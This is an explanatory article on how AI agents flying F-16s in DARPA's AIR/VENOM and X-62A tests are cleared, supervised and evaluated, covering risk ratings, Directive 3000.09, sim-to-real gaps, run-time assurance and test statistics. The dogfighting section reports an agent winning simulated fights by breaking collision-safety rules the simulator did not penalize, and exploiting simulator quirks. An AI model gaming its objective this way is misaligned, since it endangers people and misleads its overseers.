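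His contrast still holds in other ways. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, listed what the X-62A lacked: real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, and missions other than air combat. The intercepts added one kind of real-world sensor, and the T-38 may have been a partly uncooperative opponent if it wasn't reporting its position. They didn't test whether an agent can combine data from several sensors that disagree, cope with jamming, or coordinate with other jets, all of which the combat tests planned for VENOM would require.

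For VENOM, though, this is still mostly a plan. So far, the most demanding public test of an AI-flown F-16 with live sensors took place on the X-62A.

The X-62A is also due to get a radar, RTX's PhantomStrike. The test wing's spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that installation and some limited flights should be finished by the end of 2026, with fuller tests in early 2027. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) quotes a 2024 request to industry in which the Air Force said it wanted agents to control such a radar directly, including in ways no human could. Such control may be harder with a VENOM jet's standard sensors.

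## What the AI agents were allowed to do, and who decides

AI agents on the X-62A dodged simulated missiles and intercepted a real jet, but those tests gave the agents at Eglin no permission to do the same. In military flight testing, a clearance is formal permission for a stated aircraft, maneuver or test within stated limits. If someone says that an AI-flown F-16 is "cleared", they could mean any of these:

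- The modified jet is airworthy, meaning safe enough to fly.
- Commanders have accepted the risks of a particular test plan.
- An agent may fly certain maneuvers within certain limits of height, speed and load.
- Someone may use a weapon.

An airworthy jet may have to stay on the ground because nobody has approved the test, and an agent allowed to fly a level turn may not be allowed to chase another aircraft.

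### Airworthiness and how engineers rate risk

An F-16 from a front-line squadron already has an airworthiness approval, but that approval covers a particular design and use, and the autonomy kit changes both. A U.S. Air Force airworthiness bulletin requires engineers to compare the modified jet with the service's airworthiness criteria before it is approved. Where the jet falls short, they must first remove the hazard or get a senior official to accept the remaining risk.

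The engineers rate each risk with a standard Pentagon method, MIL-STD-882E, which combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
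| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If the added auto-throttle jammed at idle just after takeoff, it could cause a fatal crash, which counts as catastrophic. If engineers think this might happen occasionally, the risk is high. If they add a way for the pilot to overpower the auto-throttle, the likelihood of a crash might drop to remote and the risk to serious. Making a crash even less likely can reduce the risk to medium but never to low, because a crash would still be fatal.

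The rating determines who has to accept the risk. A program manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs, and high risks go to the service's top acquisition official. The U.S. Air Force (2023) requires its safety office to keep a database of the serious and high risks that these officials accept. Under a separate Air Force bulletin, the assessment of such a risk then goes to the Technical Airworthiness Authority, the engineering official who decides whether the aircraft may fly.

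The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* applies to programs that modify aircraft, so it should cover VENOM. A jet with only low or medium risks can get a lasting certificate, while one with a serious or high risk usually gets a more limited flight release. The Air Force has not said which the VENOM jets have. The office that manages the F-16's design was probably involved in the approval, since Wilson thanked the "System Program Office", presumably that one, in DARPA's announcement.

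### Who approves a test at Eglin

The Air Force Test Center's *Test Safety Review Policy* (2020) combines rules for the whole center with additions for Eglin's 96th Test Wing. It sets out three main steps:

1. The test team identifies the hazards that the test creates and writes a plan to control them. The plan's author, the unit's test safety officer, a project pilot or engineer, and a senior leader of the unit sign it.
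2. A safety review board examines the plan. The board includes technical experts and an independent reviewer with operational experience, and it can change the team's risk rating.
3. A commander decides whether to approve the test. The greater the risk, the more senior the commander.

A squadron commander can approve a low-risk test. Before a 2018 revision, approval had to come from a group commander, one level up. Approval for riskier tests can go as high as the commander of the Test Center.

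"Low risk" means something different here than in the airworthiness table, because the board considers the hazards a test adds to ordinary flying. Bill Gray of the Test Pilot School used the term in this sense for the X-62A's AI tests. If the July flights at Eglin had the same rating, the commander of the 40th Flight Test Squadron could have approved them. But their rating is not public, and it may well have been higher, since the kit was new and the VENOM jets may have nothing like the X-62A's safety trips.

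The 2018 revision also let members of the test unit serve as independent reviewers. These reviewers know the aircraft well but may be reluctant to delay a flight their colleagues have worked toward for years. The policy partly acknowledges that any review has limits, since it directs everyone involved to keep looking for hazards after the test is approved.

The Air Force Test Center has apparently issued a newer edition of the center-wide rules. The new edition still leaves the detailed procedure to each wing, but some approval levels may have changed.

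### Permission for a particular agent

Test teams divide a flight into tasks and write the instructions for each on a test card. A card for an AI agent might include a climb from 15,000 to 20,000 feet at 350 knots, with an instruction for the pilot to take over if the speed drops below 300 knots. (These figures are invented.) Under this card, the agent has permission to fly that climb on that flight. That permission is much narrower than a human pilot's qualification, which covers a whole type of aircraft.

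VENOM's test cards are not public, but some outer limits are known. Under the Test Center's policy, a safety approval does not authorize anyone to break Air Force rules or go outside the flight manual. A team that needs to do so must get a waiver, which the safety board must see. So the ordinary F-16 flight manual presumably limited the July flights, unless the program had a waiver.

DARPA wants to test many agents, so it matters whether each one needs a full review. The policy allows a short memorandum for a major change to the test plan if the safety planning stays the same. A memorandum might be enough for a new agent if the plan relies on the kit and the pilot to stop any bad command. If the plan instead relies on evidence that one agent flies smoothly, the board would have to review any agent that replaced it. How engineers write the safety plan could therefore affect the pace of testing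 as much as the kit's design does.

### From ground tests to the first AI flight

The Air Force has not published any of VENOM's approvals, but the order of the tests shows roughly when the program must have had them. The simulator runs and the months of ground testing that King describes would have given the airworthiness officials and the safety board much of their evidence.

A VENOM jet needed both an airworthiness approval and a test approval before it could take off in June, even with a human flying. The June check flights could reveal problems that rarely appear on the ground, such as a connector coming loose under vibration or in a hard turn.

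Flying the modified jet first without an agent also made faults easier to trace. If an agent had controlled the first flight and the jet had rolled unexpectedly, engineers would have had to work out whether the agent, the kit or the new wiring was responsible.

An AI agent took control by July 16, less than seven weeks after the earliest possible check flight. The short interval suggests that the June flights exposed no serious problem. It is unclear whether the July flights needed a new approval or whether one test plan covered both months and made the AI flights conditional on the June results.

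### What the agent is known to have done in July

An agent controlled the jet between a manual takeoff and a manual landing, but nobody has published a list of maneuvers, a minimum altitude or a maximum load.

The July flight most likely consisted of tasks simpler than dogfighting, such as holding altitude, turning, climbing and changing speed. Valpiani said in Aerospace America's report that the agents would move on to dogfighting once they had demonstrated basic flight operations. Other details could suggest that the agent had already practiced it. DARPA's announcement mentions the earlier X-62A dogfights and calls the agents for the next phase "combat agents", and the Aerospace America report opens by saying that agents have begun flying under "exactly the same conditions" as human pilots in training.

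In September, Aviation Week wrote that AI systems "routinely fly mock dogfights" within visual range, in an article illustrated with a VENOM photograph. The claim is about AI systems in general, and the X-62A flights are enough to explain it, so it is weak evidence that a VENOM jet had flown a dogfight by then.

### Dogfighting and its training rules

Valpiani said the agents would go through a series of tests similar to a human fighter pilot's training. They would move from basic flight operations to "basic fighter maneuvers", the Air Force's name for dogfighting practice.

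This step puts another aircraft close by, so the agent has to follow rules meant to prevent collisions. In training, US fighter pilots generally stay at least 500 feet from each other and above a minimum altitude that they treat as the ground. Anyone can end the fight by calling "knock it off" on the radio, and everyone stops maneuvering.

Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each approach each other at about 1,500 feet a second. If they start one nautical mile apart, they will be within 500 feet of each other in less than four seconds. An agent can comply with the limit only if it has accurate data on the other jet's position and turns early enough. The agent may also have no way to receive the radio call. The test pilot would then have to stop the agent, which adds a delay after someone has already seen a danger.

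Agents may also learn to win by breaking the rules. In DARPA's simulated dogfights of 2020, the winning agent often attacked head-on with its gun at close range, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. The simulation didn't penalize this, so the tactic worked. Developers can subtract points for getting too close, but if the penalty is small, the agent may still score higher by taking the risk.

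### One against one at longer range

The next tests are fights between two aircraft, first within visual range and then beyond it. At longer range, the agent has to find its opponent with sensors and decide when to shoot. Valpiani said the agents would use the same "weapons flyout models" as the operational fleet. These models predict where a missile would go after launch.

The agent also waits longer to learn whether a decision was good. In a dogfight, it can see the effect of a turn within a second or two. But suppose it fires a simulated missile from 20 nautical miles at a jet flying toward it at 900 feet a second. If the missile averages 2,900 feet a second, it arrives after about 32 seconds. If the opponent turns away at launch, the missile needs about a minute and may run out of speed first.

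### Two against two, then four against four

In two-against-two fights, each jet has a wingman. Valpiani said this "adds a whole extra degree of complexity" because an agent has to communicate with another aircraft, stay out of its way, divide up targets, manage weapons and follow the safety and training rules.

The number of pairs that could collide rises quickly as jets are added. Two jets form one pair, four form six, and eight form 28. An agent that tracks only its opponent could hit its own wingman.

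Choosing targets also gets harder with more jets. If two jets each pick one of two opponents, there are four possible combinations, and two of them leave one opponent free to attack. With four jets on each side, there are 256 combinations, and only 24 cover every opponent. The agents therefore need a shared plan and a way to repair it if jamming cuts off their communications.

Four against four is the last step in the sequence. Valpiani estimated that a new human pilot takes one to two years to become proficient at it. VENOM has only six jets, so a fight with eight real aircraft would need at least two others, though DARPA could simulate some instead. Every VENOM jet will have its own test pilot, so four AI-flown jets would still need four people to supervise them.

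Valpiani said the agents would face electronic warfare and simulated weapons at some point, but did not say where in the sequence. Electronic warfare leaves them with missing or false radar data. Simulated weapons let them practice shooting without endangering anyone. Nothing leaves the jet, and a computer calculates the missile's path and whether it would have hit.

### The timetable and progress since August

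In August 2026, Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reported that the tests would expand from one aircraft to several over the next 12 to 24 months.

This roughly fits DARPA's original plan. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI ‘reinforcements’ to bolster US air combat capability*, AIR was to last four years, with a first phase of 18 months and a second of 30. BAE Systems announced its first-phase contract in 2024, so a four-year program starting then would end in 2028, with little room for a long delay at any step.

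DARPA and the Air Force have not announced any dogfights or multi-aircraft tests with VENOM jets, but the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is due to receive AIR's agents, has already flown aircraft together. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that two of the program's uncrewed jets performed coordinated air combat maneuvers in Nevada on October 26, using Shield AI's Hivemind software. Coordinated maneuvers are easier than fighting two opponents, but AIR's agents will still have to compete with software that already flies these aircraft. The agents' best chance of doing better is probably in combat beyond visual range with unreliable information.

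### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's main policy on AI and weapons is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

If an agent could choose a target and fire, and the pilot could only stop it, the weapon would be "operator-supervised" autonomous under the directive, not semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people often confuse these terms. VENOM's "human on the loop" label describes how the pilot supervises the flying, not who would choose a target.

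The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve every shot. Developers must test a system in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. If the system can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Operators also need clear ways to turn its functions on and off.

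Before formal development begins, most autonomous weapons need approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They need approval again before the military fields them, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Some systems are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks.

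A new version of the directive may be coming. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum is dated June 5, so the deadline was September 3. As of early December, the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest one the Pentagon has published.

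In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about an update that would speed up fielding, compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for expanding the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software and networks that link sensors to weapons. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, the directive might apply more clearly to an agent such as AIR's, wherever it was installed.

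### Does the directive cover simulated weapons?

The directive applies to the testing of autonomous weapon systems, but it excludes unarmed platforms, including those with people aboard. A VENOM jet that carries no live weapon and only simulates missiles seems to fit the exclusion. The July flights fit it more clearly, since no account of them mentions a real or simulated weapon.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side. An F-16 is a combat aircraft with a built-in gun, and the directive covers the design and development of weapons as well as their use. It also requires senior review of a conventional weapon system modified to be autonomous. If DARPA is developing an agent to choose targets and fire real missiles later, the simulated shots could be part of developing an autonomous weapon.

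Even on that reading, the three officials may not have to approve the current tests. They give their first approval before formal development, and AIR is still a research program. The text doesn't mention simulated weapons, so the Pentagon's lawyers would have to decide. The public may not learn what they decide, since DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss reviews of specific weapons.

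Whatever the legal answer, if the agent decides when to fire the simulated missiles, DARPA is testing how it would behave as an autonomous weapon, even though nobody is in danger. If the test pilot chooses each target first, the arrangement is closer to a semi-autonomous weapon. DARPA hasn't said which arrangement it plans to use.

Two Collaborative Combat Aircraft have already fired real missiles at digital targets over the Mojave Desert. Minadeo (2026), in *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, reports that Anduril's YFQ-44A fired one in July and General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired another in November. The Air Force has not publicly said who authorized either firing, or whether a person or the software chose when to launch.

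## What simulations and test flights can show about an agent's safety

Officials who decide whether to give an AI agent more freedom need evidence of how it behaves, and so far most of that evidence probably comes from simulators. While engineers developed the VENOM kit, DARPA trained agents through "thousands of hours of simulation and modeling", according to Aerospace America. That could mean hours of computer time or hours of simulated flying, which may differ greatly because the simulators run faster than real time. At 20 times normal speed (an invented figure), 1,000 hours of computer time on one machine would produce 20,000 hours of simulated flying.

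### How VENOM uses simulation

King reported that VENOM's simulated fights began in 2024 with one against one and had grown to two against two by April 2025. The Air Force hasn't said why results might differ when engineers run the same scenario 1,000 times. The agent might choose partly at random between similar commands, or the simulator might change the wind or the opponent's moves.

Suppose the agent wins 940 of 1,000 simulated fights, loses 50 and flies into the ground in the other 10. The ten crashes are more useful to engineers than the excellent average. If all ten followed a steep dive away from a missile, the engineers could ask the developers to penalize low dives more heavily, then run the scenario again. Simulation is very good at exposing failures like this because a simulated crash harms no pilot or aircraft.

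Simulation is less good at proving that no failures remain, especially if the agent trained in the same simulator. An agent can learn to exploit a simulator's quirks, so it may perform better there than in flight.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends simulators that the government owns and runs independently of the developers. Nobody has said whether the engineers at Eglin test the agents in a different simulator from the one used to train them.

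### Why an agent can fly well in simulation and badly in the air

For example, in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a neural network in simulation to steer a 2.9-kilogram drone toward another drone using a camera. The network controlled the throttle and control surfaces directly.

To build the simulation, the researchers flew the drone three times and measured how it responded. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, their best models scored about 0.8 for lift but less than 0.3 for roll. They varied the drone's simulated properties by up to 30 percent as training progressed, so that the network would learn to cope with the models' errors. They also simulated a noisy camera that reported targets late and sometimes lost them for a while.

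In the real world, the software that found the target in the camera image was still less reliable than the researchers had expected. It struggled most when the drone approached from behind, where the target looked very thin. They therefore tested the steering separately by giving the network an artificial target, first stationary and then moving. Eventually the drone intercepted real, maneuvering targets.

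One network made successful interceptions in real flight, which shows that a network trained in simulation can fly a real aircraft. It does not show how often such networks will do so, because the researchers had trained more than 120 with varying success and discuss only that one.

Sensing could also be the harder part for VENOM. Air Force test pilot Gregory Search writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that an agent on the X-62A received data about its opponent directly, possibly as fewer than 100 numbers. Real sensors can produce megabits of data a second, some of it wrong. A radar warning receiver may report a threat that isn't there, and an infrared camera may lose a jet against the sky.

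Search also notes that a jet without GPS may have to rely on instruments whose position error grows by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After half an hour, the jet could be about 2,400 feet from its computed position. An agent that uses such positions to stay 500 feet from another aircraft could hit it.

Leaving delay out of a simulator causes a different kind of error. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of research on tiny drones, reports that simulators often assume motors respond instantly, though measurements show a lag of about 0.15 seconds. An agent trained without this lag may command a turn, detect no response, command a harder turn and then turn too far. An F-16 has different lags, but at 450 knots it travels about 114 feet in 0.15 seconds.

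*ASTER* (2026) measured the overall gap between simulation and real flight for a four-rotor drone carrying a hanging load. The drone took 0.98 seconds to fly a loop in simulation and 1.34 seconds in reality, or 37 percent longer. Its top speeds differed by only about 5 percent, so comparing speeds alone would have made the simulation seem very accurate. Over two loops, the difference in time fell to 9 percent.

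*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) also reports that small drones followed their targets less accurately in real flight than in simulation. A measure of error that gives more weight to persistent errors rose by 35 to 60 percent, although every controller eventually settled on its target.

The gap between simulation and reality in basic flying may be smaller for an F-16, because engineers have decades of data on how it handles. They know less about how an enemy will behave, and the details of a missile can decide a long-range fight. In *BVR Gym*, Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024) describe a public simulator for such fights that assumes the enemy's position is known and estimates missile performance from open sources, since the real figures are secret. They warn that small changes in equipment can drastically change the outcome.

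DARPA presumably has better missile data. But VENOM flights with simulated missiles can't show whether those data are right, because a computer model will also determine whether each shot hits. If that model overstates the missile's range, an agent may learn to fire too early in simulation and then appear to succeed in the air.

### What a series of clean tests proves

Even if every test goes well, a short series leaves room for a high failure rate. If an agent has a probability p of failing in each trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often ask how large p could be before a clean series became very unlikely, meaning a chance below 5 percent. Solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

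upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Example | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One AI flight | 95% |
| 5 | Five simulated dogfights | 45% |
| 14 | The Guardrails tests | 19% |
| 21 | The ACE test flights | 13% |
| 1,000 | One scenario in a simulator | 0.3% |

An agent that failed in 13 percent of flights would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of completing 21 flights without a failure. The real failure rate could be far lower, even zero, but 21 flights are too few to show that. Counting all the ACE flights as free of failures also gives the agents the benefit of the doubt, since the Air Force hasn't said how often the X-62A's automatic safety trips took control.

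An AI agent beat a human pilot 5–0 in five simulated dogfights, as The Washington Times (2024) recalled. If "failure" means losing a match, this result doesn't rule out an agent that would fail in 4 matches out of 10 against the same pilot.

If more than about 20 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flights without a failure. Hobbs and Li report that civil aircraft electronics must have a catastrophic fault rate no higher than about one in a billion, which would take three billion failure-free trials to show. Engineers can't fly that many, so they also analyze the design, which is much harder with a neural network.

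### Why those figures are too optimistic

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that their conditions are a random sample of those the agent will meet. Neither assumption holds for VENOM's simulations or test flights.

A simulator's errors affect every run. If the simulated aircraft always loses 200 feet less altitude than a real one when pulling out of a dive, all 1,000 results will be wrong in the same direction. Another 1,000 runs would lower the calculated bound from 0.3 to 0.15 percent without correcting the error.

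Running one scenario 1,000 times also reveals little about how an agent would behave in others. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that repeating the same conditions doesn't adequately test a system that might face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. Ten factors such as wind, distance and the opponent's speed, each with ten possible values, produce ten billion combinations.

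Engineers choose the conditions for test flights. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* describes a plan for flying a neural network in which the team chooses every scenario in advance, scripts some, and tries all of them in simulation first. No adversary takes part. This is sensible for safety, but engineers will normally fix or drop a scenario that goes badly in the simulator, so the flights mostly cover conditions that already looked safe.

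Testers can also choose conditions that are harder than normal use. The pilot in the Guardrails flights tried to break the limits, so the filter's failure rate in ordinary flying could be well below 19 percent.

Rare conditions are the biggest problem. Suppose an agent's radar confuses two targets in 1 fight out of 100, and the agent fails half the time when this happens. Its overall failure rate is 0.5 percent, but if the test plan never includes radar confusion, even a million fights won't reveal the problem. The guidebook therefore recommends automated searches for unusual cases. A search program might keep changing the simulated radar error and the distance between the targets, moving toward the combinations that bring the agent closest to failure.

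### Retraining an agent makes old results less useful

Michae Blaine, the 40th Flight Test Squadron's program manager for VENOM, told King that the team finds ways to improve the program with each flight. If an improvement involves retraining the agent, the retrained agent is a new test article, and results from the old version may not apply to it.

Suppose developers retrain an agent because it pulls out of dives too late. Training adjusts numbers throughout the neural network, and many of them also affect how the agent flies toward an opponent head-on. The new version might handle head-on passes worse even if it handles dives better. Engineers can often trace which functions in an ordinary program use a line they changed, but tracing the effects of a change through a neural network is very hard.

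The ACE team kept changing its software over its 21 flights, but the 13 percent upper bound is calculated as if all the versions were identical. The Air Force hasn't said whether a different version flew each time. If so, each version had only one flight, and the upper bound for the last version would be 95 percent. That is too pessimistic if most changes were minor or didn't affect the agent.

Showing a failure rate below even 5 percent would take 59 flights without a failure by the same version of an agent. Since an updated agent could be flying on the X-62A in as little as 14 hours, developers can replace a version long before it has made that many flights.

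The best remedy is regression testing, in which engineers repeat old tests after each change. Fast simulation makes this practical. If a fight lasts five minutes and the simulator runs at ten times real time, one computer can repeat 1,000 fights in about eight hours, and 100 computers can do it in five minutes. Engineers could then reserve flight time for maneuvers where the simulator has been inaccurate.

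The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational test plans for AI to explain how often developers retrain it and which tests they repeat afterward. It also requires test data that developers haven't seen, and warns that training twice on the same data can produce different models. However, the 2024 edition doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, the method most likely used to train VENOM's agents, because the Pentagon considered its procedures for testing such systems immature. The manual is also meant for systems the military is acquiring, so it probably wouldn't bind a DARPA research program.

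The Pentagon's 2025 guidance is broader but only advisory. It includes the autonomy guidebook and a companion for AI in general, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

### What fixed limits do and don't solve

Run-time assurance is a good answer to the retraining problem because engineers don't have to prove the fixed limits again for each agent. Evidence about the monitor can therefore build up over many flights while the agents change. Hobbs and Li consider run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying neural networks that control aircraft.

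Engineers still need to check that a new agent doesn't use the controls in ways the tests never covered, such as reversing them rapidly. In a simulated flight, van Hamersveld and colleagues' network moved the drone's rudder rapidly back and forth, swinging the nose from side to side. Earlier versions had done the same with the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up and down.

Limits on flying also can't make an agent fight well. An agent could fly straight and level, well inside the flight envelope, while a missile approached. It could mistake a friendly jet for an enemy and fire at it, or chase a decoy until it ran short of fuel. Preventing these mistakes requires other safeguards, such as having a person confirm each target, and new tests whenever developers change how the agent makes decisions.

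A strong case for letting a new agent fly may therefore do little to show that its tactics can be trusted. DARPA's July announcement supports this distinction. In it, Valpiani presented the flights as an advance in test infrastructure and said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and whether it can be trusted.

### Will the results carry over to uncrewed jets?

DARPA plans to move its agents from F-16s to an uncrewed aircraft, and Valpiani told Aerospace America that the tests were "really kind of the final step in proving out the technology".

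This is partly right. An agent's ability to combine sensor data, divide targets with a wingman or decide when to shoot shouldn't depend much on whether someone is aboard, as long as the new jet has similar sensors and weapons. These are also the skills the X-62A tested least.

The agent's flying is less likely to carry over to an uncrewed jet. In the VENOM F-16s, engineers have to keep the g-load low enough for the pilot. Keeping that cap on an uncrewed jet would give up one advantage of having nobody aboard, but raising it would let the agent fly harder turns than the VENOM tests covered. The new jet will also accelerate and turn differently from an F-16, so developers may have to retrain the agent anyway.

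The pilot also makes the agent's task easier by taking off, landing and probably handing over the jet in steady flight. An agent on an uncrewed jet may take over after a rough launch or with a damaged sensor, and no pilot would be aboard to notice. Other software could handle takeoff and landing, but engineers would need to test how it passes control to the agent. A person on the ground might supervise, but couldn't feel the jet move and could lose the radio link.

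The Department of Defense guidebook treats the X-62A as a surrogate, or stand-in, for the aircraft that an agent will eventually fly. It recommends testing first in simulations and on cheap drones, then on fighter surrogates, and finally on the real aircraft, and it warns that results from a surrogate may not carry over. VENOM's F-16s are better surrogates than the X-62A because they have the fleet's own sensors, but they are still surrogates, so their results could shorten the testing of an uncrewed jet but not replace it.

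### Learning from the pilot's interventions

A pilot who stops a bad maneuver may prevent a crash, but engineers then can't find out what the agent would have done next. If they leave out the interrupted runs, the agent will look safer than it is.

Suppose an agent flies 100 runs and the pilot takes over in four. Leaving those four out gives 96 clean runs and an upper bound of about 3 percent on the failure rate. Counting them as failures raises the bound to about 9 percent, which may be too harsh because a cautious pilot sometimes takes over when the agent would have recovered.

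Engineers could learn more by replaying the four runs in a simulator. They would set the simulated jet to the speed, height and attitude recorded at the takeover, then let the same version of the agent continue. Repeating this 1,000 times for each run, with small changes in wind and sensor error, would show how often the agent recovered. If it always recovered in three of the runs but crashed in 700 of 1,000 replays of the fourth, the best estimate would be 0.7 crashes per 100 runs.

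Self-driving car companies already simulate what would have happened if a human had not intervened. In 2020 Waymo published data on more than six million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, mostly with a person ready to take over. It counted 18 real collisions and minor contacts, plus 29 that occurred only in these simulations, more than 60 percent of the total.

A replay is only as accurate as the simulator, and the simulator may be least accurate when something unexpected happens, which is also when pilots are most likely to take over. Engineers can partly check its accuracy by starting the replay ten seconds before the takeover. If the simulated jet's path differs greatly from the recorded one during those ten seconds, they shouldn't trust the rest of the replay.

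The results are useful only if engineers also record exactly what the agent sensed and which version was flying. The Air Force has described giving feedback to VENOM's developers after flights but hasn't said whether it replays interventions.

### Who will check the evidence

DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, also issued the 2024 manual. In its annual report for fiscal 2024, it called digital models important but said that testers must use live data to check and update them. The 2025 guidebook also describes simulation as a complement to live tests, not a replacement. It adds that complete testing before fielding is often impossible, so the military will probably have to keep testing autonomous systems while units use them.

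That would create more work for an office that has become much smaller. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that so small an office might not be able to oversee critical programs adequately. Hegseth said in the order that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law didn't require. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

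The cut probably has little direct effect on VENOM, since Air Force squadrons at Eglin run the tests and AIR is a research program. It could matter more if AIR's agents join the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, because the office oversees operational tests of major weapons. Its staff might then have to judge agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the 2024 manual has no procedures for such agents.
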